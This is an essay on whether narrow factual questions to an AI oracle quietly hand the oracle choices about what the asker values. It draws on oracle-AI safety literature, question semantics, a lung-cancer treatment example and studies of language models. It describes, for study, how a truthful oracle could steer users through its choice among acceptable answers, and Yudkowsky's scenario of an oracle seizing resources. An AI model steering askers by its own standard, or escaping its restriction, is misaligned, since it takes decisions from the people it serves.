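# Whether narrow factual questions to an AI oracle also delegate choices of ends

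## What an oracle is asked for and what the asker keeps

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). It does not, for example, move money, run machinery or write to anyone unprompted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, and *Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 article that gives this definition, is an early full treatment of the idea. The article starts from the worry that a very capable AI would have great power to steer the future by goals that may be flawed, and that getting the goals right has turned out harder than people expected. Restricting the system to answers looks like a way around this difficulty. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* defines an oracle in the same way, as Grace (2014) summarises it in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. The book compares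 the oracle with bolder designs, including the genie, which carries out commands, and the sovereign, which acts in the world without waiting for commands.

People hope an oracle would be safe for two different reasons. One is that its influence is limited, since it affects the world mainly through a person who reads the answer and then acts. The other is that this person supplies the goals, so if the machine only reports how things are, nobody has to build a correct account of human values into it.

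The asker is the person or body that puts the question to the oracle and acts on the answer. An end is something the asker wants for its own sake, such as a longer life or freedom from pain. The term also covers how much weight the asker gives one such thing against another. A means is an action someone chooses because it serves an end. The claim to be tested is that an asker who requests only facts supplies all the ends and uses the facts the oracle reports to choose a means.

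Many factual questions clearly leave the choice of ends with the asker. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol learns that it is about 78 degrees Celsius at normal pressure, but nothing about what to want. It is less clear whether the asker keeps that choice when a question sounds just as factual but its answer directly affects a decision about something they care about.

Much of the safety case depends on the claim. If it holds, people can get much of the use of a very capable AI without first having to specify what humans value. If it fails, an oracle that never says anything false could still determine, question by question, what people pursue and what they give up for it. Checking the answers would not reveal the problem, because they would all be true. One oracle may also serve many askers, so a weighting of goals that none of them chose could affect all their decisions at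 once.

### Does answering already take a goal?

The best-known objection to oracles predates the 2012 article and concerns a different set of goals, the machine's own. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues against a proposal that people kept reinventing. According to this proposal, an AI that only answers questions, instead of trying to do anything, needs no goals and does not even need to be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that shares the full range of humane values.

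Yudkowsky replies that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Almost all the strings of text a machine could return to a question are nonsense or false, so something has to pick out the right one. Before that, something has to plan what to learn, distil sensory data into knowledge and, in the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind, rewrite the program until it is very intelligent. Each of these results would be extremely improbable if the machine's memory were random. Yudkowsky uses the word optimisation for a process that reliably hits such small targets, and measures its strength by how small a target it can hit relative to the space of possibilities.

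Yudkowsky suggests that people overlook this because they consult their own experience of answering. Someone asked "What time is it?" says "7:30" with no sense of having wanted anything. Yet they wanted to answer, looked at a carefully designed watch they had earlier bought, and turned their head with a skill that goes back to infancy. Because all of that stays in the background, answering can seem separable from wanting and striving.

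The argument does establish that accurate answers take work to produce. How much more it establishes depends on what one means by a goal. An eight-digit pocket calculator hits a small target, the one correct display out of a hundred million possible ones, but few people would say it wants anything. Yudkowsky half concedes the point about words ("You can quibble about terminology") and insists only that the optimisation has to be there and has to be powerful. But the frightening consequences require a system that plans its own learning and looks for whatever would help, not just one that hits a small target. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference pages, summarises Yudkowsky's account of how they could come about. More computing power would make correct beliefs easier to reach, so a system pursuing correct beliefs might turn all the matter around it into computing hardware,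 killing everyone in the process.

Whether an oracle has goals is a separate question from whether the asker still chooses their own ends, and evidence about either is weak evidence about the other. Even if Yudkowsky is right that every capable oracle has a goal of answering questions, such an oracle can tell someone that it is half past seven and leave them to decide what to do with the evening. If he is wrong and an oracle can be as goalless as a printed table, a patient who picks a treatment from a printed table may still be relying on the view of what matters held by whoever chose the columns.

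In one passage of the essay that does concern the asker, Yudkowsky wonders whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as the asker does, so that it would warn the asker if anything of value were about to be lost. This is a problem for a defender of the clean division, because an oracle that volunteers warnings needs some estimate of what the asker would mind losing, and so no longer deals only in facts. If it volunteers nothing, the division stays clean, but the asker has to think of every question that matters. Yudkowsky also considers the extreme case of the first possibility, in which an oracle that knew which questions people ought to ask would not need the people.

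Critics and defenders of oracles disagree less here than the titles of their work suggest. Yudkowsky does not deny that somebody could build an oracle, but he says that making a machine answer questions "the way the programmers meant them" is itself a large problem in Friendly AI, because what a person means is not a natural category. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

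### Advisors, question-answerers and predictors

People have used the word "oracle" for several kinds of machine, and the claim about goals holds better for some than for others. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which is based on an older draft by Daniel Dewey, first separates oracles that pursue their own goals from systems that only compute outputs from inputs. The second group has three informal types, which LessWrong describes as follows.

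An advisor gathers data about the world and answers the question "What ought we to do?". A question-answerer also gathers data, but answers a particular question that someone asks it. A predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability for each way the data might continue. Given the records of ten thousand patients, for instance, it would give the probability that the next record shows a recovery.

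The claim about goals doesn't hold for an advisor, because working out what people ought to do requires a standard of better and worse. An advisor must therefore have ends built in before anyone consults it, and LessWrong therefore classes building one as "FAI-complete", meaning at least as hard as building a Friendly AI. Predictors look safer in this respect, although people may act on a prediction and so change the outcome it predicted.

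The claim applies naturally to the question-answerer, but the same entry notes that a question-answerer may be hard to tell from an advisor. The grammar of the question doesn't distinguish them. "Which treatment should I have, if all I want is the best chance of being alive in five years?" is phrased as a request for advice, yet the asker has stated the end in full and lacks only a fact. "Which treatment is better?" sounds factual, but a patient who means to book whatever treatment the answer names will get advice from it, and the oracle will have had to find a standard of "better" somewhere. The two machines differ in where the standard came from, and one has to look at the asker's decision to find that out.

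### What an answer can do to a decision

A true answer can change an asker's actions in three ways. For example, a patient with lung cancer might be choosing between surgery and radiation.

- The answer can lead the patient to *a better means to the same end*. The patient wants the best chance of being alive in five years, has heard that radiation gives it, learns that surgery does, and switches.
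- The patient can come to *weigh existing ends differently*. After reading about deaths on the operating table, the patient would give up more years of later life than before to escape the same small risk of dying this month.
- The patient can adopt *a new end*. The answer mentions that some patients join clinical trials, and the patient, who had never considered it, begins to care about helping later patients for its own sake.

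People consult an oracle to find better means to their goals. A patient who reverses a decision on learning a new figure has lost no control, so the reversal alone is no evidence against the claim that the asker supplied all the goals. Only a new goal, or a change in how the patient weighs existing ones, bears on that claim. An observer will often find it hard to tell whether such a change has happened, since the switch in treatment looks the same from outside either way.

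Even a real change in what somebody wants does not show that they gave up the choice. People revise what matters to them after a funeral or a talk with an old friend, and nobody says the friend chose for them. Influencing an end means being part of the cause of its changing, while delegating an end means leaving the choice of what to pursue or how to weigh it to another, even unintentionally.

Influence and delegation can each occur without the other. The patient who reads the figures, thinks for a week and concludes that the coming year matters more than it used to seem has been influenced but has delegated nothing. Another patient already cares a great deal about the coming year but doesn't say so. The oracle compares the treatments by survival after five years and names surgery, and the patient books the operation. This patient's desires haven't changed, but something other than the patient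 decided how much the coming year should count against the fifth. That is at least a candidate for delegation without influence, and a test that looked only for changed desires would miss it.

Delegation can be sensible. Patients often have good reason to tell surgeons to do what they think best, and they know they are delegating. The danger to the safety case comes from askers who delegate while believing they have only looked something up. People disagree about how much an asker must leave open before a question counts as delegation, but any answer has to account for askers who delegate without noticing.

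### The case of the two treatments

The example of the patient choosing between surgery and radiation comes from a real experiment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between the two treatments after reading summaries of their results. To study the effect of presentation, they showed different groups the results in different forms, some with the treatments named and some without.

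The psychologist Amos Tversky worked on that study. His later paper with Daniel Kahneman, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), reprints the figures as respondents saw them.

| Of 100 patients who have | Alive after the treatment period | Alive at one year | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

The counts are cumulative, so the 34 surgical patients alive at five years are among the 68 alive at one year, who are among the 90 who survived the operation and the period just after it. The numbers are more than forty years old and were used as material for an experiment, so they are not the odds a patient faces today. They are useful here because there are few of them and anyone can check the source.

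The 1982 respondents were imagining an illness, so they might have chosen differently with their own lives at stake. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) had earlier interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to a risk of immediate death. Surgery carries that risk, though it might offer longer life expectancy and better five-year survival than radiation. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, radiation was preferable for several of them. They concluded that the choice of therapy should depend on what patients want as well as on objective measures of survival. Two patients who believe the same figures can therefore have good reason to choose differently.

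Suppose a patient who is eligible for both treatments can consult an oracle that has only the figures in the table. Its answers are true, and it has no stake in which treatment the patient picks. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss how to measure an oracle's accuracy and how an oracle might exploit its users' psychological weaknesses, but these assumptions set both problems aside. The patient has ends but does not describe them to the oracle, because the patient thinks the matter is factual. The patient asks only, "Which treatment has better survival, surgery or radiation?"

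## How much a question leaves the oracle to decide

The patient's question has two true answers, since the table shows surgery ahead at five years and radiation ahead at both earlier dates. An oracle that must name one treatment can truthfully name either, and a patient who trusts it will book the one it names.

Asking for the boiling point of ethanol leaves the oracle almost nothing to decide, while asking "How should I live?" leaves it nearly everything. Since the 1950s, philosophers and linguists have studied what makes a reply an answer to a question, and we can use their work to describe fairly exactly how much a question leaves open.

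### A question as a division of possibilities

In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed three principles: an answer is a statement; the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility; and to know what a question means is to know what counts as an answer to it. In *Questions*, a survey of the field, Groenendijk and Stokhof use these principles to picture a question as dividing all the ways the world might be into separate regions, one for each answer.

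The question "How many of 100 surgery patients are alive at five years?" divides the possible worlds into 101 regions, one for each number from 0 to 100. The complete answer is the number for the region that contains the actual world, which is 34 on the table's figures. "More than 20" is only a partial answer, because it rules out 21 regions and leaves 80. Finding the right region may take a lot of work, but the oracle has nothing to choose, since only one complete answer is true.

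Groenendijk and Stokhof call this the "Uniqueness Assumption" and list questions that may break it, such as "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" If two shops sell the paper, naming either one is a true and satisfactory answer. Hamblin's own later theory, from 1973, allowed several true answers at once, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* objects that it gave no clear test of what a possible answer is. A newer theory, inquisitive semantics, gives a clear test, which is whether a reply resolves the issue that the question raises. It also allows answers to overlap.

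Some philosophers, such as David Braun, have a much looser standard and count any information about the subject as an answer. By that standard, "someone over three inches tall" correctly answers a question about who was President of the USA in 1978. Nobody could act on such a reply, even if Braun's theory of the word "answer" may be defensible. To measure what a question leaves to an oracle, we therefore have to count the replies that would satisfy the person who asked.

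### What the asker is trying to decide

Whether an answer satisfies the asker depends on what the asker is doing. When a flight attendant asks a passenger stepping off a plane "Do you know where you are?", "Helsinki" is a satisfactory answer. The same reply to a taxi driver at the end of a ride shows that the passenger is lost. Robert van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, uses examples like this to argue that the words of a question do not settle how it divides up the possibilities, and that its meaning is underspecified until we know the asker's decision problem.

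A decision problem has three parts: the actions *A* that the asker is considering, the probabilities *P* that they give to the ways the world might be, and the utilities *U*, numbers for how good each action would be in each case. The expected utility of an action, EU(*a*), is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities. EU(*a*, *C*) is the same average after the asker has learned some fact *C*. The usefulness of learning *C* is then

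UV(*C*) = max EU(*a*, *C*) − max EU(*a*),

where each "max" picks out the best action in *A*. In words, it is the value of the best choice after hearing the answer minus the value of the best choice before.

Suppose the patient has not seen the table and cares only about being alive in five years. They know that one treatment leaves 34 of 100 patients alive and the other leaves 22, and they think it 70% likely that radiation is the better one. If utility is the number alive out of 100, radiation has an expected utility of 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 22 = 30.4, and surgery has 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 34 = 25.6. Without asking, this patient would choose radiation. If they learn that surgery is the treatment that leaves 34 alive, surgery becomes the best choice, with a utility of 34, so the usefulness of the answer is 34 − 30.4 = 3.6.

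That figure understates the answer's effect, because the 30.4 was based on a mistaken expectation. An older statistical measure, which van Rooy also discusses, compares the new choice with the actual result of keeping the old one. By that measure, the answer raised the chance of being alive by 34 − 22 = 12 percentage points.

A patient who cares only about living through the treatment might ask the same question. The five-year answer is just as true, but it is useless to this patient because it has no bearing on the treatment period. Van Rooy proposes that when a question has several readings, the hearer takes the one most useful to the asker. People do this easily when they know one another's plans. But the oracle does not know this patient's utilities, including how much the coming year matters to them compared with the fifth.

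So an oracle that interprets the question helpfully has to estimate the patient's ends, and one that uses a fixed reading applies a weighting that did not come from the patient. The theory was meant to explain how people understand each other, not how oracles should work, but this conclusion is hard to avoid. If the oracle correctly guesses that this patient cares about five-year survival and says "surgery", the answer serves the patient's own end and does no harm. But the patient can't tell from the word "surgery" whether the guess was right.

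The same paper offers a good reply for a defender of the clean division. One question is finer than another if every complete answer to it also settles the other. A theorem of the statistician David Blackwell implies that the finer question is at least as useful to every asker, whatever they believe or want, as long as getting the answer takes no money, time or effort. If neither question is finer, each is more useful than the other to some asker. "Which treatment is ahead at one year?" and "Which is ahead at five years?" therefore suit different patients, but a request for all six figures in the table serves both kinds of patient at least as well. A patient who makes that request does not need the oracle to have information about what they want.

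The weak point is that the asker may have too much to read. Anyone can read six numbers, but few patients can read ten thousand medical records, so in harder cases someone has to condense them. Van Rooy prefers the coarser of two equally useful questions, which leaves out detail that could not affect the decision. The answerer again needs the asker's utilities to know which detail to leave out.

### Latitude and what depends on it

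The *latitude* of a question is the range of different answers that the asker would accept as true and to the point. It is different from the length of the answer. The first thousand digits of pi make a long answer, but the oracle has no choice about any of them. "Surgery or radiation?" takes one word to answer, and the oracle may be free to choose either. Latitude concerns the facts in the answer, not the wording. "34 are alive" and "66 have died" report the same fact, so even a question with no latitude leaves the oracle some choice of words.

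Wide latitude in choosing an answer may not matter. Someone who asks for an interesting fact about the history of surgery would accept thousands of answers and do nothing differently after any of them. It is therefore also necessary to measure how much the asker's actions would depend on which acceptable answer they received. Even a difference in action can be harmless. If a tourist can buy a newspaper to the north or to the south and is happy to walk either way, the oracle can truthfully send them in either direction and they will still get the paper.

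In a companion paper, van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, works through a case where the difference does matter. An asker wants to know who is sick, and would accept one name. There are three equally likely situations and three possible actions, with these utilities:

| Who is sick | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Only D | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Both C and D | 1 | 4 | 4 |

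If C and D are both sick, the answerer can truthfully name either. An asker who hears "C" will take action 1, because it has the highest average payoff over the two situations in which C is sick (2.5, against 1 and 2 for the other actions). An asker who hears "D" will take action 2, which averages 5.5 over the situations in which D is sick. Since both are sick, the first asker gets 1 and the second gets 4.

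Van Rooy calls a policy for such cases an answer rule. Asking the question is worth 1 on average if the answerer always names C when both are sick, and 2 if the answerer always names D, which is as much as a full list of the sick would be worth. An asker who thinks the two rules equally likely should value the question at 1.5.

An oracle asked "Which treatment has better survival?" is in much the same position as the answerer when both are sick, and whoever built it has given it an answer rule, perhaps without meaning to. In the table above, one rule is better than the other by the asker's own utilities, so an answerer who knew those utilities would know which name to give. The patient's case is worse because the treatment the oracle should name depends on a weighting that the patient has not stated and may not have worked out.

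### Six versions of the patient's question

The two measurements make it possible to grade questions that look similar. Here the oracle can still use only the table's figures.

| Question | True answers the patient would accept | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 surgery patients are alive at five years? | 34 | One answer, so nothing turns on the oracle's choice |
| Which treatment leaves more patients alive at five years? | Surgery | The same |
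| Which treatment has better survival? | Surgery, or radiation | Opposite bookings |
| What should I know about survival after each treatment? | Up to 63 selections from the six figures | A leaning either way, or an informed choice |
| Which treatment is better for me? | Either one, by whatever standard the oracle applies | Opposite bookings, perhaps on grounds the patient never hears |
| What should I do? | Any course of action, including neither treatment | Almost anything |

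The steps down this list are very uneven. Leaving out "at five years" hardly changes how the patient's question sounds, but the question then has two answers instead of one, and they lead to opposite treatments. The question about better survival is still narrow in the ordinary sense, since it concerns a stated matter of fact and specifies the form of the answer. A narrow question can therefore have latitude where latitude does the most damage.

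Asking "What should I know about survival?" instead raises the number of possible answers from two to as many as 63, because the oracle can report any combination of one or more of six figures. By that count the oracle has far more freedom. But if it reports all six, the patient can see that the first-year and fifth-year figures conflict and decide which matter more. Someone who ranked questions only by how much freedom they leave the oracle would steer the patient towards a one-word answer, which is worse for them.

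The list also has no obvious gap. This shows that any boundary won't follow the grammar of the question, though it doesn't yet show that there is no boundary.

### Twenty narrow questions

An asker who tries to stay safe by asking only yes-or-no questions can still get a complete plan from the oracle, just as if they had asked "What should I do?" Suppose the patient has 1,048,576 possible plans for the coming year, counting combinations of treatment, hospital, dates, work and travel. That is 2^20, so twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one plan. Each question need only be something like "Is the best plan in the first half of those that are left?"

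The defender can object that this arithmetic measures how much twenty answers can convey, not how much the oracle chose. The objection holds when each question has exactly one true answer and the patient decided beforehand how to turn the answers into a plan. The oracle then has only one truthful sequence of answers to give, and the patient has chosen the plan themselves.

But each question with two acceptable answers can double the number of plans the oracle can choose among. If three of the twenty questions are like this, and each combination of answers leads to a different plan, the oracle can truthfully steer the patient to any of eight plans. With ten such questions it can reach 1,024, and with twenty it can reach them all. "Is the best plan in the first half?" is such a question, because it doesn't say what "best" means. An oracle that applied its own standard consistently in all twenty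 answers would lead the patient to the plan that is best by that standard, even though it only ever answered yes or no.

People also rarely settle all their questions in advance, and each answer shapes the next question. If a patient asks "Does radiation have better survival?", the oracle may truthfully answer "yes" based on one-year figures or "no" based on five-year figures. After a "yes", the patient asks how many sessions radiation takes, which clinic is nearest and whether they can keep working, whereas after a "no" they ask about surgeons and recovery times. Each later question may have only one true answer. Someone who checked the conversation line by line would then find that only one question in twenty left the oracle a choice, even though its answer determined which treatment the later questions were about.

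### The question a better-informed asker would have put

So far the oracle has answered the question it received, but a helpful person often answers the question the asker would have asked if they had known more. Suppose someone asks for the best route to their dentist appointment this evening. A direct answer names a road and a time to leave. If the dentist is ill and the appointment is cancelled, it is better to tell them that, because a better-informed asker would have asked whether the appointment was still on.

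Almost anyone on the way to the dentist would want to know that the dentist is ill, and the news serves an end the asker already had. The oracle could go further and suggest ordering dinner for the free evening, or ignore the dentist and recommend borrowing a generator before a likely power cut. These replies might be even more useful, but they rest on more guesses about how the asker wants to spend the evening and which risks they care about.

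An oracle that looks for a better question than the one asked can help more, but it also decides more, because it has to work out which of the many things the asker doesn't know would matter most to them, and that depends on their ends. The better question also depends on how much more the oracle imagines the asker knowing. A patient who knew only that one treatment does better at first and the other does better later would ask for the figures at each date. One who knew more about medicine might ask about pain, or about treatments that nobody had mentioned. Some better-informed version of the patient would ask each of these questions, so the oracle has to pick one.

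A literal oracle avoids all this, but it would give directions to a doctor's surgery that was closed, and it would answer "surgery" to a patient who would have been put off by the deaths during the operation. For that patient, the least presumptuous improvement is probably to say that the answer depends on the date and give the figures. This still goes beyond the question, but only to point out what the question left open.

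At the extreme, the asker stops asking their own questions. An oracle's owner could have a simple program ask it every minute, "What is the most important thing I could know now?" The oracle would still only answer questions, but it would have enormous latitude and would be choosing what its owner thinks about all day.

### What people ask for in practice

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how often people already ask chatbots for more than facts. They use "oracle" in a different sense from *Thinking inside the box*, to mean a role that users give an ordinary language model when they treat it as an authority on subjective personal matters.

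Their typology covers four tasks: understanding oneself or others, judging whether something is right or reasonable, choosing an action, and expressing oneself. For each task, they separate requests for a verdict from requests for help in reaching one. A user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" is asking the model to make the decision, which in this case is explicitly a choice of ends. Asking for ways to identify fitness goals is a request for help in making that decision oneself.

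Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort about 68,000 public prompts from two collections. On a test sample, it agreed with each of two human annotators more than 70% of the time across nine categories. Personal questions of these four kinds made up 18% of the prompts in the larger collection, from 2023 and 2024, and 38% of those in the smaller one, from 2026. People asked for a verdict in over 90% of the prompts about beliefs (what somebody intended or whether something was fair). They did so in only about 45% of the prompts about choosing an action, and in the rest they asked for options or likely consequences. People seem more willing to hand over a judgment than a decision, but a judgment about what is reasonable can still settle a decision.

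The team also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories. Within each person, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. But such requests stayed roughly level as a share of all their messages, and the older public collection showed no overall rise either.

Before seeing the results, the donors said which roles they used AI for most. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. They ranked verdict-seeking roles near the bottom or left them out in 49% of the cases where such a role was among their three most common uses, compared with 19% for other roles. Asking the model to decide was the most common role in their messages, but they ranked it third. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Some of the gap may come from donors interpreting the role descriptions differently from how the classifier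 applied them, and 52 regular users who agreed to upload their histories are not a representative sample of the public. Still, 92% accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing it.

Many people would also rather have the verdict. Cheng and colleagues trained models to give less oracle-like replies, and people preferred these to the original models' replies 46% of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, people chose the less oracle-like one 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split.

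The study excludes factual questions, so it would probably not count a patient who asks which treatment has better survival. Its donors misjudged how often they had asked for a decision, even though their own wording showed it. The patient's wording shows no such request, so people are unlikely to be better at noticing what questions like this leave the oracle to decide.

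## Choosing the terms and the measure of the answer

The patient's question has two true answers because "better survival" can be measured in more than one way. To answer, an oracle has to replace those words with a *measure*, a quantity that stands for what the asker cares about, such as the number of patients alive after five years. Many words in factual questions need a measure. For some of them, choosing it also requires judging what is worth having, even though the words look as factual as "boiling point".

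### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a concept *thick* when it both describes and evaluates. "Courage", "kindness" and "well-being" are standard examples, while "good" and "right" are thin because they evaluate but describe very little. To call someone well is to say that they have a certain level of health and are not lonely or depressed, and that this is a good way to be.

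"Safe", "effective" and "healthy" work in much the same way. The chance that a drug causes a stroke is a fact, but whether the drug is safe also depends on how much stroke risk its benefits justify. A drug is effective if it produces the result somebody wanted, so a drug that shrinks tumours without prolonging life is effective if the goal was smaller tumours but not if it was longer life.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls scientific claims that depend on such words *mixed*. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. The judgment may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person).

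One of Alexandrova's examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Even if the evidence about commuters is excellent, somebody had to choose one of these measures first, and that choice limits what a study can find. Researchers who use only life-satisfaction questionnaires will miss a person who complains constantly but is doing well, and those who measure only emotions will miss a tortured artist whose life is going well.

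The claim "Surgery gives better survival than radiation" is mixed by this definition. It is about what a treatment causes, but testing it requires first judging when it matters to be alive.

Alexandrova describes two dangers. *Imposition* happens when scientists use a measure that the people they study have good reason to reject, as when economists proposed to measure national well-being by emotions alone, although citizens might also care about kindness, trust or justice. *Inattention* happens when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgment, as when a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The patient who asks about better survival faces both dangers, since the oracle may impose the date at which survival is measured, and the patient may not notice that other dates were possible.

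### What it means to pick a date

Suppose the patient gives a weight *w*1 to being alive at one year and a weight *w*5 to being alive at five years, and suppose that nothing else matters and that the two simply add up. The survival figures then give each treatment a score:

surgery: 68*w*1 + 34*w*5

radiation: 77*w*1 + 22*w*5

Surgery scores higher when 12*w*5 is greater than 9*w*1, that is, when *w*5/*w*1 is greater than 0.75. A patient who cares equally about both dates should choose surgery, by 102 to 99, but one who cares half as much about the fifth year as about the first should choose radiation, by 88 to 85.

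An oracle that answers from the five-year figures alone in effect sets *w*1 to zero, and one that answers from the one-year figures alone sets *w*5 to zero. Few patients would choose either weighting. The five-year oracle names the right treatment for every patient whose ratio is above 0.75, so it might serve most patients well, but it names the wrong treatment for every patient with a lower ratio.

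Even with equal weights, the comparison isn't neutral, because the result depends on which dates are included. Adding the end of the treatment period, when 90 surgical patients and all 100 radiation patients are alive, reverses the result. With all three dates weighted equally, radiation comes out ahead by 199 to 192.

Using average length of life avoids choosing a date, but it still involves a weighting, because it counts every year equally, whenever it comes. If deaths fall evenly between the dates in the figures, 100 surgical patients live a total of 283 years in the first five years, compared with 286.5 for 100 radiation patients. Surgery leaves 12 more people alive at that point, so it gives the longer average life overall if the survivors of either treatment live on average another three and a half months or more. In the 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people who saw life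 expectancy found surgery substantially more attractive than people who saw the chances of surviving to successive dates.

*Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* had already challenged the physicians' default four years earlier. It reported the 1978 interviews by McNeil and colleagues, in which patients were quite averse to a risk of immediate death. That aversion can determine which treatment is better for a patient. If a patient gives weight 1 to each of the later dates, radiation is the better choice when living through the treatment period has a weight above 0.3.

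A strong preference for the near future isn't necessarily a mistake. *Probabilities and preferences* (Sommers and Zeckhauser, 2008) describes a patient who looks forward to a daughter's wedding next year and will not consider any treatment with a significant risk of early death. Five-year survival is the wrong measure for this patient, who cares most about living until the wedding.

It is less clear how many patients are like this. *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, which asked people to choose between imaginary treatments, found that the chance of being alive at five years mattered most to them, and that over half always took the option with the highest chance of survival. That supports the five-year default. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people choosing for themselves took radiation more often than people advising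 patients. If that holds outside simulations, someone who picks a date on behalf of others will tend to give the early months too little weight. Some patients care about neither date. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a study of newer lung cancer drugs, discusses people who accept a risk for a small chance of lasting survival. An average or a five-year figure can hide that chance.

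### Software with longer life built in

Doctors have already used software that made this kind of choice. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system of the 2010s, used a cancer patient's records to give the doctor a ranked list of treatments. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that the ranking aimed only at the longest possible life, a goal that the individual patient had not chosen and that doctors and patients could easily overlook. People with a terminal illness differ in whether they want more chemotherapy or comfort.

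McDougall gives the goal as maximising lifespan but also reports that the system ranked treatments by disease-free survival. These two measures can produce different rankings. A patient who lives for ten years after treatment, but whose cancer returns in the second year, does well on lifespan and badly on disease-free survival. Even a critic looking for the hidden goal can substitute one measure for another.

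One reply is that the software only gave evidence-based advice, so patients could bring in their own goals when they discussed the list with their doctor. McDougall had considered this and thought that discussion came too late, because the patient's values should produce the ranking. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" software, which would rank the treatments by each patient's goals. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) returned to the dispute between McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci, a critic of the argument, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*.

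Much of the later research on Watson measured how often its recommendations agreed with the decisions of hospital teams. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review of 26 studies of the system in five countries, found agreement in 23.2% to 95.83% of cases. But agreement with doctors doesn't answer McDougall's objection, because a team that also aimed at the longest life could agree with the software about every patient, including those who wanted comfort. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease, where length and comfort of life often conflict. However, it was also lower in places with limited access to the recommended treatments, so disagreement is poor evidence of a difference in values.

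*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* questions whether it would be enough to restrict the software to medical facts, which seems to be the oracle's solution. It argues that factual outputs also have to meet standards, and that users may need to understand why an output meets them. The standard in the patient's case is the date.

### When a model mixes kinds of good

So far the oracle has understood every word and lacked only the patient's weights. Some language models also confuse one kind of value with another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart in *Value Entanglement*.

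The study started with 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each written in four versions with more and more grammatical mistakes. A second set of 68 sentences kept the acts and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In one version the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist, and in another a $7,500 Omega. The models then rated the sentences from −10 to 10 on one kind of value at a time, which the instructions always named.

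People's grammar ratings were almost unrelated to their moral ratings, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, which people had rated 8.22 on average. The table shows some of the correlations that Cho and colleagues found.

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices (log scale) |
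|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

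A model with no confusion would have numbers near zero in the first two columns and near one in the last. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings depended heavily on whether the person in the sentence was behaving well and hardly at all on the price. The confusion was mostly one-way, since the models' moral ratings stayed close to people's regardless of grammar or price. Parameter count, a common measure of model size, did not predict the confusion across models, although the larger Gemma 3 models did better on prices than the smallest.

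To check that moral content was causing the errors, the researchers examined the internal activity of three of the smaller models. For each model, they subtracted the average activity over sentences about bad deeds from the average over sentences about good deeds, which gave a direction that represented morality. When they reversed the activity along that direction while Qwen 2.5 7B rated prices, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved. Removing the direction did not work reliably, and the researchers aren't sure why.

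The evidence is weaker for prices than for grammar in one respect, because nobody asked people to price the objects. The comparison is with shop prices, and people might also undervalue a watch in an ugly story. Still, some models price objects almost perfectly, so the task is possible.

The instructions named the kind of value, as a careful asker would, but moral content still affected several models' answers. Someone who asks such a model which of two clinics is better, and explains that "better" means "cheaper", may still get an answer that partly reflects which clinic behaves more ethically. Naming the kind of value was enough for the strongest models in the study. Cho and colleagues suspect that these models may also mix the values internally and correct the result before answering, but this is a guess based on related models that only turn text into numbers, which showed strong mixing.

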